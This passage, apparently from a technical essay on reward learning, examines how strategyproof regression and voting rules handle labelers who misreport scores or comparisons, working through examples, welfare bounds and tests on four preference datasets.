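Labeler 3's response then gets a value of 2.44, but they want it to get 4. If they report 7.5 instead, the slope becomes 18/9 = 2, and their response gets exactly 4.

Least absolute error instead minimizes the sum of the sizes of the errors. Each labeler's score implies a slope, here 1, 0.5 and 2. The slope of the best line is the median of these, weighted by the features 1, 2 and 2.

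| Fitting rule | Labeler 3's report | Slope | Value of labeler 3's response | Sum of squared errors from the true scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 4 (honest) | 11/9 | 2.44 | 4.56 |
| Least squares | 7.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Least absolute error | 4 (honest) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Least absolute error | 7.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

With honest scores, least squares is slightly more accurate. After labeler 3's lie, its squared error is twice that of least absolute error.

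### Why absolute error works

Dekel and colleagues prove that least absolute error is strategyproof when each labeler cares about one response. Suppose a labeler honestly reports $y$, but the fitted function gives their response a lower value $v$. Switching to another function that gives it a value $w$ between $v$ and $y$ would reduce this labeler's error by $w-v$. It would also raise the other labelers' total error by at least as much, because the fitted function already minimizes the total error across all labelers.

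The distance between a report and the fitted value can't shrink by more than the fitted value moves, so no report can reduce it by more than $w-v$. An honest report already achieves this reduction, so no other report can make the switch more attractive.

A lie also can't move the value slightly past $y$. If it did, some mixture of the new function and the honest one would give exactly $y$. Because the total error is convex, that mixture would fit the false reports at least as well as the honest function does, which we have just ruled out. The program needs a fixed way to break ties, such as choosing the function with the smallest norm.

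The proof works for any convex class of functions, meaning one that contains every mixture of any two of its members, and not only for linear models. Dekel and colleagues also show that the rule is group strategyproof, so no group can lie in a way that helps some of its members and hurts none. A coordinate-wise median of three or more weights doesn't guarantee this.

Squared error is not strategyproof because a labeler's influence on the fit grows with the distance between the score they report and the fitted score, so they can gain influence by exaggerating. Dekel and colleagues prove that under any convex loss whose slope grows without limit, a labeler can gain by lying whenever the fitted score for their response differs from the one they want, as long as the model could have produced the score they want.

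Their theorem doesn't cover losses such as $\ln(1+e^{|f(x)-y|})$, whose slope never exceeds 1, but labelers can gain by lying under these losses too. If two labelers score the same response 0 and 2, the fit is 1 by symmetry. The second labeler can raise it to 2 by reporting 4 instead.

If the loss grows more slowly as the error increases, a labeler can gain instead by reporting a less extreme score. Dekel and colleagues use the square root of the error to fit one number to the scores 1, 2, 4 and 6. The best fit is 2. If the last labeler reports 4 instead of 6, the fit moves to 4, which is closer to that labeler's true score, because scores nearer the fit have more influence on it.

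### Weights, penalties and percentiles

Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, extend the result by showing that the designer can give labelers different weights, based only on public information, and can add any fixed convex penalty on the fitted function. Least absolute error with the usual penalties on large parameters is therefore still group strategyproof.

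This seems to cover quantile regression as well, although Chen and colleagues say it doesn't. Quantile regression multiplies errors by $q$ when the score is above the fit and by $1-q$ when it is below. With $q$ = 0.4, it gives a somewhat cautious reward model that sits below most of the scores. They present 20 data points for which someone with a score of 7.4 appears to gain by reporting 2,000. But the loss for one score is

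$$\tfrac12|y_i-f(x_i)|+(q-\tfrac12)\,(y_i-f(x_i)).$$

In the second term, the part that depends on $f$ doesn't involve the scores, so it is a fixed linear penalty, which their theorem allows. So quantile regression with consistent tie-breaking must be group strategyproof. I suspect the apparent gain comes from how their software broke ties or computed the fit.

Chen and colleagues also describe how every strategyproof rule must treat a single labeler. The other labelers' reports determine two limits, $\ell_i$ and $h_i$, and the fitted value at labeler i's response is the median of $y_i$, $\ell_i$ and $h_i$. In the example, labeler 3's limits are 1 and 2, so any report above 2 gives a fitted value of 2. This is the same median argument as for a single weight, except that each labeler now has a different outcome and all the outcomes must lie on one line. Chen and colleagues couldn't turn this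 description into a list of strategyproof rules.

### Resistant lines

There are other strategyproof ways to fit a line besides least absolute error. *Strategy-Proof Estimations for Simple Regression* (Perote Peña and Perote Peña, 2003), a working paper that became a journal article in 2004, proposed a family based on repeated medians. The designer picks two sets of points. For each point in the first set, the program finds the median direction to the points in the second. It then takes the median of those directions and draws the line through the corresponding pair of points.

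They claimed that this is strategyproof if the sets don't overlap or if one contains the other. Chen and colleagues found counterexamples to both claims. In one, the first set is (1, 0), (3, 1), (5, 1.9) and the second is (0, 1), (2, 2), (4, 3), where each pair gives a response's feature and its score. If everyone reports honestly, the line is flat at 1. If the labeler whose response has feature 4 reports 1.8 instead of 3, the line rises to 1.8 at that response, which is closer to the 3 they want.

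The claim does hold if the two sets are identical, if all the features in one set are smaller than all those in the other, or if the sets don't overlap and one has a single member. In the second case, the rule is the resistant line, an older method from statistics that picks the line for which the median error is zero in each set.

Two different lines cross at most once, so one is above the other throughout at least one group. Suppose a lie raises the line across the whole left group. The median error in that group must be zero both before and after the lie. Somebody in the group whose true score was on or below the old line must therefore have reported a higher score, and the new line is further from the score they want. The same reasoning applies to a group of liars, and to percentiles other than the median.

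Chen and colleagues extend this to $d$ features and an intercept by using $d+1$ groups. A flat boundary in feature space must be able to separate any of the groups from the others. With two or more features, they don't know whether such groups can always include a fixed fraction of the labelers, so the method may ignore most of the data. Least absolute error is much easier to use.

There is some evidence that the choice of rule affects how people behave. In *Strategic behavior in regressions* (2014), a laboratory experiment by Javier Perote, Juan Perote-Peña and Marc Vorsatz, people misreported more under least squares than under the resistant line. Only the least-squares estimates were seriously biased, and participants never earned less under the resistant line.

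### How much accuracy it costs

Chen and colleagues measure a rule's accuracy by dividing its sum of squared errors by that of least squares on honest scores. They prove that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below 2, and that plain least absolute error guarantees a ratio of at most N, the number of labelers. With a thousand labelers, these bounds are 2 and 1,000.

Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, weight each absolute error by the square root of the response's leverage, which measures how strongly the model can change its prediction for that response. With $d$ coefficients, including any intercept, the ratio is then at most $d+1$. No strategyproof rule has a better guarantee, even if the designer first draws the rule at random.

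The weights matter when one response is unusual. Suppose ten labelers each give a score of 0 to a response with feature value 1, and an eleventh gives a score of 9 to a response with feature value 9. Under unweighted least absolute error, the ten outweigh the eleventh by 10 to 9, so the slope is 0 and the squared error is 81. For a line through the origin, leverage is proportional to the square of the feature value, so with the new weights the eleventh labeler outweighs the ten by 81 to 10. The slope is then 1 and the squared error is 10, close to the least-squares minimum of 8.9.

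Randomizing within the rule can do much better if labelers want to minimize their expected absolute error. For a line through the origin, the program uses least squares half the time. The other half, it draws one labeler with probability equal to their leverage and fits that labeler's score exactly. In the three-labeler example, labeler 3's leverage is 4/9. If they exaggerate by 1, their error falls by 4/9 when the program uses least squares. When it draws a labeler instead, they have a 4/9 chance of being drawn, which would raise their error by 1, so exaggerating leaves their expected error unchanged overall.

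The ratio for this rule is at most 1.5. With more coefficients, a similar rule fits the scores of about $d/2$ labelers exactly and guarantees a ratio of

$$2-\frac{1}{\lceil d/2\rceil+1}.$$

For ten coefficients this is 1.83, compared with 11 for a deterministic rule. But this improvement depends on how labelers feel about risk. Huang and colleagues prove that randomization doesn't improve the worst case if labelers instead want to minimize their expected squared error.

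### Labelers who score several responses

Least absolute error stops being strategyproof when one person controls several scores. Dekel and colleagues give an example in which the program fits a single number. Labeler 1's true scores are 1, 1 and 0, and labeler 2's are 0, 0 and 1. With three 1s and three 0s, 0 and 1 fit equally well. The tie-breaking rule picks 0, which leaves labeler 1 with an average error of 2/3. If labeler 1 instead reports 1, 1 and 1, the fit becomes 1 and their average error, measured against their true scores, falls to 1/3.

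Their repair, "project-and-fit", changes each labeler's scores in the same way this lie would. It first finds the function that best fits each labeler's scores alone and replaces those scores with the function's values. It then fits one function to all the replacement scores by minimizing the total absolute error.

Project-and-fit is group strategyproof when it fits a single number or a line through the origin with one feature. Its total absolute error is at most three times the minimum, and no strategyproof rule has a better guarantee, even with two labelers. The factor is 3 because the fitted number is a median of medians, so at least a quarter of the original scores are on each side of it. At worst, the best number is closer than the fitted number to three quarters of the scores and further from the other quarter.

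A designer with a rough guess at the answer, perhaps from an earlier reward model, may be able to improve on this. In *Strategyproof Learning with Advice*, Balkanski and Zhu (2024) add copies of the designer's guess to the replaced scores, much like phantom votes. If there are 60% as many copies as real scores, the total error is at most 1.5 times the minimum when the guess is right, and at most 9 times the minimum when it is badly wrong.

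Project-and-fit is not strategyproof if the line can have an intercept. Suppose labeler 1 gives a score of 0 to a response with feature 0 and a score of 1 to a response with feature 4, while labeler 2 gives a score of 1 to a response with feature 1 and a score of 0 to a response with feature 2. A line can fit either labeler's scores perfectly, so the first step changes nothing, and the overall fit is $x/4$. Labeler 2's average error is then 5/8. If labeler 2 instead reports 1 for both responses, the overall fit is a flat line at 1, and labeler 2's average error falls to 1/2.

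Dekel and colleagues conjecture that if the reward has two or more features and each labeler scores at least three responses, every strategyproof rule that can produce every linear function is a dictatorship. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't prove the conjecture, because labelers can't hold every possible ranking of the functions. The evidence for the conjecture comes from Border and Jordan, who showed that relaxing separability even slightly can force a dictatorship. A dictatorship would be a poor choice here because its error can be arbitrarily many times the minimum.

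### What carries over to reward models

Linear rewards on fixed features form a convex class of functions, so the guarantee for least absolute error still holds. It does not carry over to fine-tuning a whole neural network, because averaging the outputs of two networks generally gives a function that no single network of the same size can produce. If the model has enough features to match every score exactly, no labeler has a reason to lie under any of these losses, but a penalty on large weights usually prevents an exact match.

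Labelers usually give comparisons rather than scores, and may have to lie to bring the reward gap closer to the one they want. Suppose four labelers compare the same two responses, and the first three split two to one for A. The fourth thinks A is better by 0.1. If the fourth labeler honestly chooses A, the fitted Bradley–Terry gap is ln 3, or about 1.10, but if they choose B, it is 0, which is much closer to 0.1.

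A designer could ask labelers how much better one response is than another. Under a linear reward, the gap between their scores is a linear function of the difference between their feature vectors, so the designer can fit the reported gaps by least absolute error. This method is strategyproof for labelers who each report one gap and care only about that gap.

The harder problem is that most labelers care about more than one score. In Dekel and colleagues' search example, the query is "Jaguar", and an animal lover gives the car maker's site a low score so that pages about the big cat will rank higher. Someone who cared only about the car site's score would have no reason to do this.

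The same difficulty arises when labelers care about the trained policy. In the three-labeler example, labeler 2's honest score of 1 implies a slope of 0.5, and least absolute error fits a slope of 1. This is too steep for them if they care about their response's score. But if they like the feature and don't mind the model drifting from the original, they want the steepest slope they can get, because it makes the trained model use the feature more. They can raise the slope to 2 by reporting a score of 4.

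No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply strategyproof regression to a reward model. Kleine Buening and colleagues come closest, but they take medians of separately estimated parameters instead of fitting one function to everyone's scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* discusses their method and several payment schemes for eliciting honest feedback, but not regression. Huang and colleagues note that the same incentives arise when people give feedback to a model they have a stake in. However, their results cover only linear regression, and they leave deep learning to future work.

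## What truthfulness costs, and how to test the assumptions

Strategyproof rules ignore how strongly people feel, or limit how much it counts, so they sometimes pick an outcome with lower average welfare than the best available. The 1/N bound describes the worst case when labelers may hold any preferences. Under the restrictions in the earlier sections, the loss may be much smaller. Its size depends on how preferences are spread across the labelers and on whether real labelers' preferences satisfy the restrictions.

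### The median's welfare guarantee

Kleine Buening and colleagues give a guarantee for the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, which takes a median of the labelers' estimated weights on each feature and hedges against estimation error. If the achievable policies fill a box and labelers are honest, then with probability at least 1 − δ its average welfare falls short of the best possible by at most

$$c\sqrt{\frac{d\log(N/\delta)}{N}}\;+\;c\,N\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(N/\delta)}{m}}\;\max_i\|z_{\pi^*}\|_{\Sigma_i^{-1}},$$

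where $\pi^*$ is the policy with the highest average welfare and c is a constant. They argue that the same bound holds if labelers exaggerate.

The part with m comes from estimating weights from comparisons. It contains a factor of N, so adding labelers makes it larger unless each labeler also answers far more comparisons. With 2,387 labelers, 15 features and 57 comparisons per labeler, about the size of a real dataset discussed below, the estimation part is about 1,200 and the other part is 0.08, ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage. To bring the estimation part below 1 with 100 labelers and 10 features, each labeler would have to answer more than 100,000 comparisons.

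This factor of N comes from the proof, which adds up the errors in all the labelers' estimates. But a median never moves further than the largest error in its inputs. If the designer gives each weight its own confidence interval, which the incentive guarantee already required, and all labelers answer the same queries, then the estimation part on the box [−1, 1]^d is at most $2\sqrt d\,\kappa f$. Here f is the confidence radius and κ measures how well the queries cover all policies. With 15 features, √d is 3.9, and it replaces a factor of 2,387. However, the queries now have to cover every policy, not only the best one.

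The other part of the bound, of order √(d/N), has a more serious problem. Average welfare depends on the mean of the labelers' parameters, but the algorithm uses the median. In their March 2025 version, Kleine Buening and colleagues rely on a lemma that the mean and median converge as N grows, for any distribution of weights with thin tails. The lemma is false for skewed preferences. If two thirds of labelers have a weight of +1 on a feature and one third have −5, the mean is −1 and the median is +1, however many labelers there are.

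The proof requires that the probability of a labeler's weight exceeding the mean by a given amount be well below one half. In the example, two thirds of labelers have weights 2 above the mean, so adding labelers makes it more certain that the median is also 2 above the mean.

If the feature can range from −1 to 1, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Average level of the feature | Average welfare |
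|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | −1 | 1 |
| Ignore the labelers and set the feature to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random dictatorship | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Median | 1 | −1 |

The median does worse here than ignoring everyone.

The lemma would still fail if preferences were assumed to be symmetric. If half the population has a weight of +6 and half has −4, the distribution is symmetric around its mean of 1. But a random sample of labelers has a majority at −4 about half the time, and then the median rule sets the feature to −1 when the group would be better off with +1. The rate of √(d/N) is correct if each weight's mean equals its median and enough labelers have weights close to that value.

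Kleine Buening and colleagues still state in the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2025 that the algorithm converges to the optimal policy under "appropriate policy coverage assumptions". Coverage concerns which comparisons people answer, so it can't bring a median closer to a mean. Convergence also needs a condition on how the weights are distributed.

Without such a condition, some loss remains even with more labelers and more data. On the box [−1, 1]^d, this loss is twice the absolute value of the mean weight, summed over the features whose mean and median weights have opposite signs. A mean and a median never differ by more than one standard deviation, so each of those features adds at most two standard deviations of its weight to the loss.

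A designer can look for this problem by comparing the signs of the mean and the median on each feature. The comparison isn't fully reliable, because labelers still have a small incentive to exaggerate, and exaggeration distorts the mean.

If earlier data show which side tends to feel more strongly, the designer can change the threshold. When labelers who want the feature raised have strength 1 and the others have strength 5, raising it increases welfare only if more than five sixths of labelers want it raised. A five-sixths threshold fixed in advance is still strategyproof, and in the example it picks the best policy.

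### The worst case for random dictatorship

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can also lose almost all of the available welfare, whatever probability it gives each labeler of being chosen. For a small example of their construction, suppose two features range from −1 to 1 and three labelers have these parameters.

| | Parameter | Favorite policy | Value of (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
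| Labeler 1 | (1.1, 0.9) | (1, 1) | 0.2 |
| Labeler 2 | (−0.4, −0.6) | (−1, −1) | 0.2 |
| Labeler 3 | (−0.4, −0.6) | (−1, −1) | 0.2 |

The mean parameter is (0.1, −0.1), so the best policy for the group is (1, −1), with an average welfare of 0.2. A random dictatorship picks (1, 1) or (−1, −1), which both have an average welfare of 0. Taking the median on each feature also leads to the policy (−1, −1).

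This doesn't contradict the 1/N guarantee for random dictatorship, which assumes that no response has negative value for anyone. Here, a labeler can be worse off than under coin tosses.

The proportion lost is extreme because the best welfare is small. Labeler 1's strong preference almost cancels the weaker preferences of the other two, which leaves little for any rule to gain. The term "unbounded" describes the loss as a ratio, not an absolute amount.

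Wojtowicz and colleagues also bound the absolute loss by how far labelers' parameters lie from their mean $\bar\theta$. Let $\psi^\star$ be the best impact for the group and $\psi_i^\star$ labeler i's favorite. Labeler i likes $\psi_i^\star$ at least as much as $\psi^\star$, so $\langle\theta_i,\psi^\star-\psi_i^\star\rangle\le0$. The group's loss when the rule draws labeler i is therefore

$$\langle\bar\theta,\psi^\star-\psi_i^\star\rangle\;\le\;\langle\bar\theta-\theta_i,\psi^\star-\psi_i^\star\rangle\;\le\;\|\bar\theta-\theta_i\|\cdot D,$$

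where D is the largest distance between any two achievable impacts. Averaging over the draw gives the bound. If everyone has the same parameter, the loss is zero.

The bound can be loose. In the example it is 2.67, while the actual loss is 0.2. The bound also includes differences between labelers that don't reduce welfare. Two labelers with parameters θ and 10θ want exactly the same policy, so drawing either one loses no welfare, but the bound still includes the large distance between their parameters.

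### Losses on four datasets

To measure the loss in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues used recorded choices from four sources. They fitted a linear reward to each participant's choices and assumed the model would face the recorded queries in use. They compared a random dictatorship, in which each participant has the same chance of being the dictator, with the policy that maximizes average welfare.

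The dataset closest to ordinary reward learning is Community Alignment, in which people in five countries compared replies from language models. Wojtowicz and colleagues kept the 2,387 annotators with at least 20 responses. They used an embedding model to turn each reply into a long list of numbers, then reduced each list to 15 interpretable features. In the smallest dataset, 19 stakeholders in 412 Food Rescue, a program that distributes donated food, made 45 choices each.

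| Dataset | Participants chose between | Features | Average majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Two patients | 5 | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment | Two replies from language models | 15 | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue | Two recipients of donated food | 7 | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine | Two groups of characters in a trolley problem | 20 | 0.41 | 41.8% |

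The majority margin of a query is the share of participants on the larger side minus the share on the smaller side. An average of 0.66 corresponds to a split of 83% to 17%, and 0.41 to about 70% to 30%. The loss falls as the margin rises, but four datasets that also differ in subject, size and number of features are weak evidence for a general rule.

The arithmetic of random dictatorship explains much of the pattern. Let $u_z$ be the participants' average reward gap on query z, and $v_z$ the share who prefer the first response minus the share who prefer the second. Random dictatorship achieves a fraction

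$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_z[u_z v_z]}{\mathbb{E}_z|u_z|}$$

of the best welfare. If the majority always preferred the response with the higher average value, this would be the average margin, with each query weighted by how much is at stake. In the kidney data, random dictatorship keeps 84.3% of the best welfare although the plain average margin is only 0.66. People must therefore agree more on the queries where more is at stake. The same is true of the other three datasets.

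The formula also shows that these percentages measure the welfare lost under random dictatorship, and a different strategyproof rule might lose less. Suppose three labelers have reward gaps of 1, 1 and −1 on a single query. Random dictatorship achieves only a third of the best welfare, but a majority vote picks the best response every time. Majority voting on each query is also strategyproof, and it loses nothing whenever the majority prefers the response with the higher average reward. Wojtowicz and colleagues' comparison doesn't include majority voting. On some data it could do worse than random dictatorship, as the example with weights of +1 and −5 shows.

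Comparing a truthful rule with the best possible welfare also overstates the welfare lost by requiring truthfulness. A designer can reach that benchmark only by knowing everyone's true preferences, and a rule that maximizes the sum of reported values gives people a reason to lie about them. Ordinary pooled RLHF doesn't reach the benchmark either. In the noiseless case where it amounts to a random dictatorship, replacing it with an explicit random dictatorship loses no welfare.

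The strength of a fitted preference also depends partly on how consistently the person answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who answers carelessly looks like someone who hardly cares, and so counts for less in the average. Some of the measured loss could therefore come from giving careless respondents equal weight.

Average welfare also doesn't show which annotators lose. On Community Alignment, random dictatorship, pooled RLHF and the welfare-maximizing policy each leave some annotators worse off than coin tosses would. When choices are nearly deterministic, welfare is most equal under random dictatorship.

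To protect people, Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a rule that maximizes average welfare among the policies that leave nobody below a chosen floor. A labeler can gain by lying under this rule. Suppose two features range from −1 to 1, two labelers have the parameter (1, 1), a third has (1, −0.5), and the floor is 0. With honest reports, the rule picks (1, 1), which gives the third labeler a welfare of 0.5. If the third labeler reports (0.1, −1) instead, (1, 1) appears to leave them below the floor, so the rule picks (1, 0.1). This raises their welfare to 0.95 and lowers that of each other labeler from 2 to 1.1.

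### Testing whether rewards are linear

All these figures assume that people's rewards are linear in the chosen features. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this by comparing the linear model with a quadratic one, which adds the square of each feature. The quadratic model can represent someone who values the first few years of a patient's life more than later ones. They fitted both models to each person separately and checked how well each predicted choices not used in the fit.

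| Dataset | Comparisons per person | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, quadratic | Log loss, linear | Log loss, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 87.8% | 89.1% | 0.285 | 0.263 |
| Community Alignment | 57 | 74.5% | 77.3% | 0.512 | 0.544 |
| 412 Food Rescue | 45 | 79.5% | 77.6% | 0.447 | 0.542 |
| Moral Machine | 69 | 60.1% | 58.6% | 1.005 | 2.024 |

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes, and lower is better. Giving both options a 50% chance every time scores 0.693.

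The quadratic model is better on both measures only for kidney allocation, where it helped 56 of the 77 people tested. That dataset also has by far the most comparisons per person. On the other datasets, the quadratic model may do worse because it has too many weights to estimate from the comparisons available, not because people's rewards are linear.

Moral Machine is the clearest case. The linear model has a log loss of 1.005 there, which is worse than always guessing 50%. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tried a model with all 190 products of two features, but its accuracy of 58.1% was no better than the quadratic model's. With 69 comparisons per person, no such test could detect much. The poor fit also casts doubt on the 41.8% welfare loss, because errors in the estimated weights can make people look more divided than they are.

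On Community Alignment, the quadratic model picks the right reply more often but has a worse log loss, because it is too confident when it is wrong. The quadratic model helped 1,079 of the 2,387 annotators. The features there already come from a nonlinear model of text, so squaring them has no obvious meaning.

The kidney data allow a sharper test because 23% of the comparisons repeat a question the person already answered. People answered 6.9% of these differently, which Wojtowicz and colleagues take to mean that no model of an individual could be right more than 93.1% of the time. On the repeated questions, the linear model is right 89.9% of the time and the quadratic model 92.5%. So people's preferences have some curvature, and the squared terms capture most of it.

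Assuming that rewards are linear when they are actually quadratic makes little difference to average welfare. On the kidney data, deploying the decisions that would be best under linear rewards reduces it by 1.1%. People's welfare under the two models has a correlation of 0.94, and the same people come out best and worst off. On the other datasets, the loss is between 0.9% and 4.0%.

This is good evidence that the welfare figures for kidney allocation don't depend on exact linearity. It doesn't show that incentives are equally robust, because the 1.1% figure is for a rule that maximizes welfare when everyone is honest. A designer can restore linearity by adding the squares as extra features, and voting on each query is still strategyproof. But taking a median on each feature is not strategyproof, because the achievable policies no longer form a box. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1 and averages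 0.5, the average of its square must be between 0.25 and 0.5, so the model can't set the two averages independently.

### Checks for the other assumptions

Single-peakedness matters when labelers vote on one weight, such as the balance λ between helpfulness and safety. The designer can train models at five values of λ and ask each labeler to compare the four neighboring pairs, starting from the lowest values. A labeler's preferences are single-peaked exactly when, after preferring the lower-λ model in one pair, the labeler never prefers the higher-λ model in a later pair.

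Someone who answers at random passes the check 31% of the time. If each answer has a 10% chance of being a slip, a labeler whose true favorite is the middle model fails 18% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer reduces the failure rate to about 5%. The four datasets can't replace this test because their participants compared individual options, not models trained with different weights.

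Separability matters when labelers vote on several weights and care about the weights themselves. To test it, the designer can ask labelers to choose between the same two values of one weight twice, with the other weights fixed at different levels each time. The labeler from the earlier example, whose utility is $-(x^2+y^2+1.6xy)$, prefers x = 0 to x = −0.8 when y is 0, but prefers x = −0.8 when y is 1. A labeler with separable preferences wouldn't switch. Since people also switch at random, the designer should compare how often they switch in this test with how often they switch when asked exactly the same question twice.

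The Moral Machine model with products of features is a related test of whether the value of one feature depends on another. It applies to features of outcomes, though, not to the reward weights that a panel might vote on.

The box assumption is about the model, so the designer can test it without asking labelers anything. For each combination of high and low features, the designer can sample many responses per prompt, pick the one that scores best on all the features together, and measure how far each feature falls short of the limit it can reach on its own.

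For a model that chooses between two given responses, the designer can calculate the shortfall directly. Let $s$ be a list of +1s and −1s that gives the desired direction of each feature, and $\alpha_z$ the difference between the two responses' features. The ratio

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_z|\langle s,\alpha_z\rangle|}{\sum_j\mathbb{E}_z|\alpha_{z,j}|}$$

is 1 for every $s$ if and only if the policies form an upright box. If half the queries have a difference of (1, 0) and half (0, 1), it is always 1. If half have (1, 1) and half (1, −1), it is only 0.5 for $s$ = (1, 1), because raising both features together is impossible on half the queries.

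Community Alignment almost certainly fails this test, because a box in 15 dimensions, even a slanted one, has only 15 edge directions, and pairs of natural replies differ in many more. A designer working with such data should therefore vote on queries, or at least replace each median with its sign and measure how much a labeler could still gain.

The assumption that features are stable is the hardest to check. If the designer freezes the model's internal features and trains only the weights on top of them, Wojtowicz and colleagues' results apply exactly to the resulting models. If training also changes the features, or if a feature is missing, the results are approximate. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave measuring the approximation error to future work.

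A missing feature can bring back the incentive to lie. Suppose the only feature is brevity, and a labeler likes brief replies a little but cares much more about accuracy. In the training queries, brief and long replies are equally accurate, so the labeler's honest answers favor brevity. After deployment, brief replies are usually less accurate, so the labeler would be better off pretending to dislike them.

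The designer can look for missing features by repeating some questions, as in the kidney data, and comparing the model's accuracy with how consistently people answer. The linear model correctly predicts 74.5% of held-out choices on Community Alignment. Without repeated questions, the designer can't tell how many of the remaining 25.5% are slips and how many reflect something that the 15 features omit. To test whether training has changed the features, the designer can refit each labeler's weights on the new features and count how many of the votes computed for them have changed.

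A simpler reason the votes may be unstable is that there is too little data per person. Wojtowicz and colleagues split each person's comparisons into random halves and used each half to estimate how much including each participant helps or harms every other participant. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.90 on the kidney data, 0.46 on 412 Food Rescue, 0.39 on Community Alignment and 0.08 on Moral Machine. Conclusions about particular people are therefore doubtful on the last three datasets.

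### When honest labels overrule everyone

Linear rewards can have drawbacks even if nobody lies and average welfare is acceptable. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) argues for judging reward learning by the standards that social choice theorists apply to voting rules. One basic standard is that if everyone prefers one response to another, the learned reward should rank it higher. Bradley–Terry fitting with linear rewards can violate this standard.

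Suppose replies come in three styles, A, B and C, and are either accurate or inaccurate. One labeler ranks the styles A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Each values their first choice of style at 2, their second at 1 and their third at 0, and values accuracy at 0.1. Each labeler answers seven comparisons and always picks the reply they prefer.

| Comparison | Times asked | Labelers who pick the accurate reply |
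|---|---|---|
| Accurate A against inaccurate A | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Accurate B against inaccurate A | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Accurate C against inaccurate B | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Accurate A against inaccurate C | 2 | 1 of 3 |

The style preferences form a cycle and cancel out, so the fitted reward scores the three styles equally and depends only on accuracy. Labelers chose the accurate reply in 9 of the 21 comparisons, so the fitted weight on accuracy is ln(9/12), or −0.29. Although all three labelers like accuracy, the model gives the inaccurate reply 57% of the time even when the two replies differ only in accuracy. If the drift penalty has a weight of one tenth and the original model gives both replies equally often, the accurate reply appears only 5% of the time.

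This happens because the linear reward uses the same accuracy weight for all three styles. If each reply had its own score, the fit could match all these labels as closely as the designer likes.

Making the rule strategyproof doesn't help. Because these labels are noiseless and every labeler answers every query, the single fitted model is equivalent to a random dictatorship. That rule is unanimous only in the sense that it picks the shared best outcome when labelers agree about everything. These labelers agree about accuracy but disagree about style, so that guarantee doesn't apply to them.

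The fit can also contradict a majority even when some linear reward would match the majority on every query. Suppose ten labelers answer three equally common queries whose feature differences (first response minus second) are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−3, 1).

| Labelers | Parameter | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0.1, 1) | First | First | First |
| 1 | (1, −1) | First | Second | Second |
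| 1 | (−1, 1) | Second | First | First |
| 3 | (−1, −0.1) | Second | Second | First |
| Votes for the first response | | 6 | 6 | 9 |

A reward with the parameter (0.1, 1) agrees with the majority on all three queries. Bradley–Terry fitting gives about (−0.33, 0.67), so the model ranks the second response to query 1 higher, although six of the ten labelers preferred the first. This happens because the responses to query 3 differ by three units of the first feature, and the fit lowers that feature's weight to match the nine votes on query 3.

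The coordinate-wise median gets both examples right, giving accuracy a weight of 0.1 in the first and returning exactly (0.1, 1) in the second. But when a choice involves several features, its ranking can contradict every labeler's preference. For the earlier three labelers, with parameters (3, −1, −1), (−1, 3, −1) and (−1, −1, 3), it ranks a response with features (1, 1, 1) below one with features (0, 0, 0), although all three prefer the response with features (1, 1, 1).
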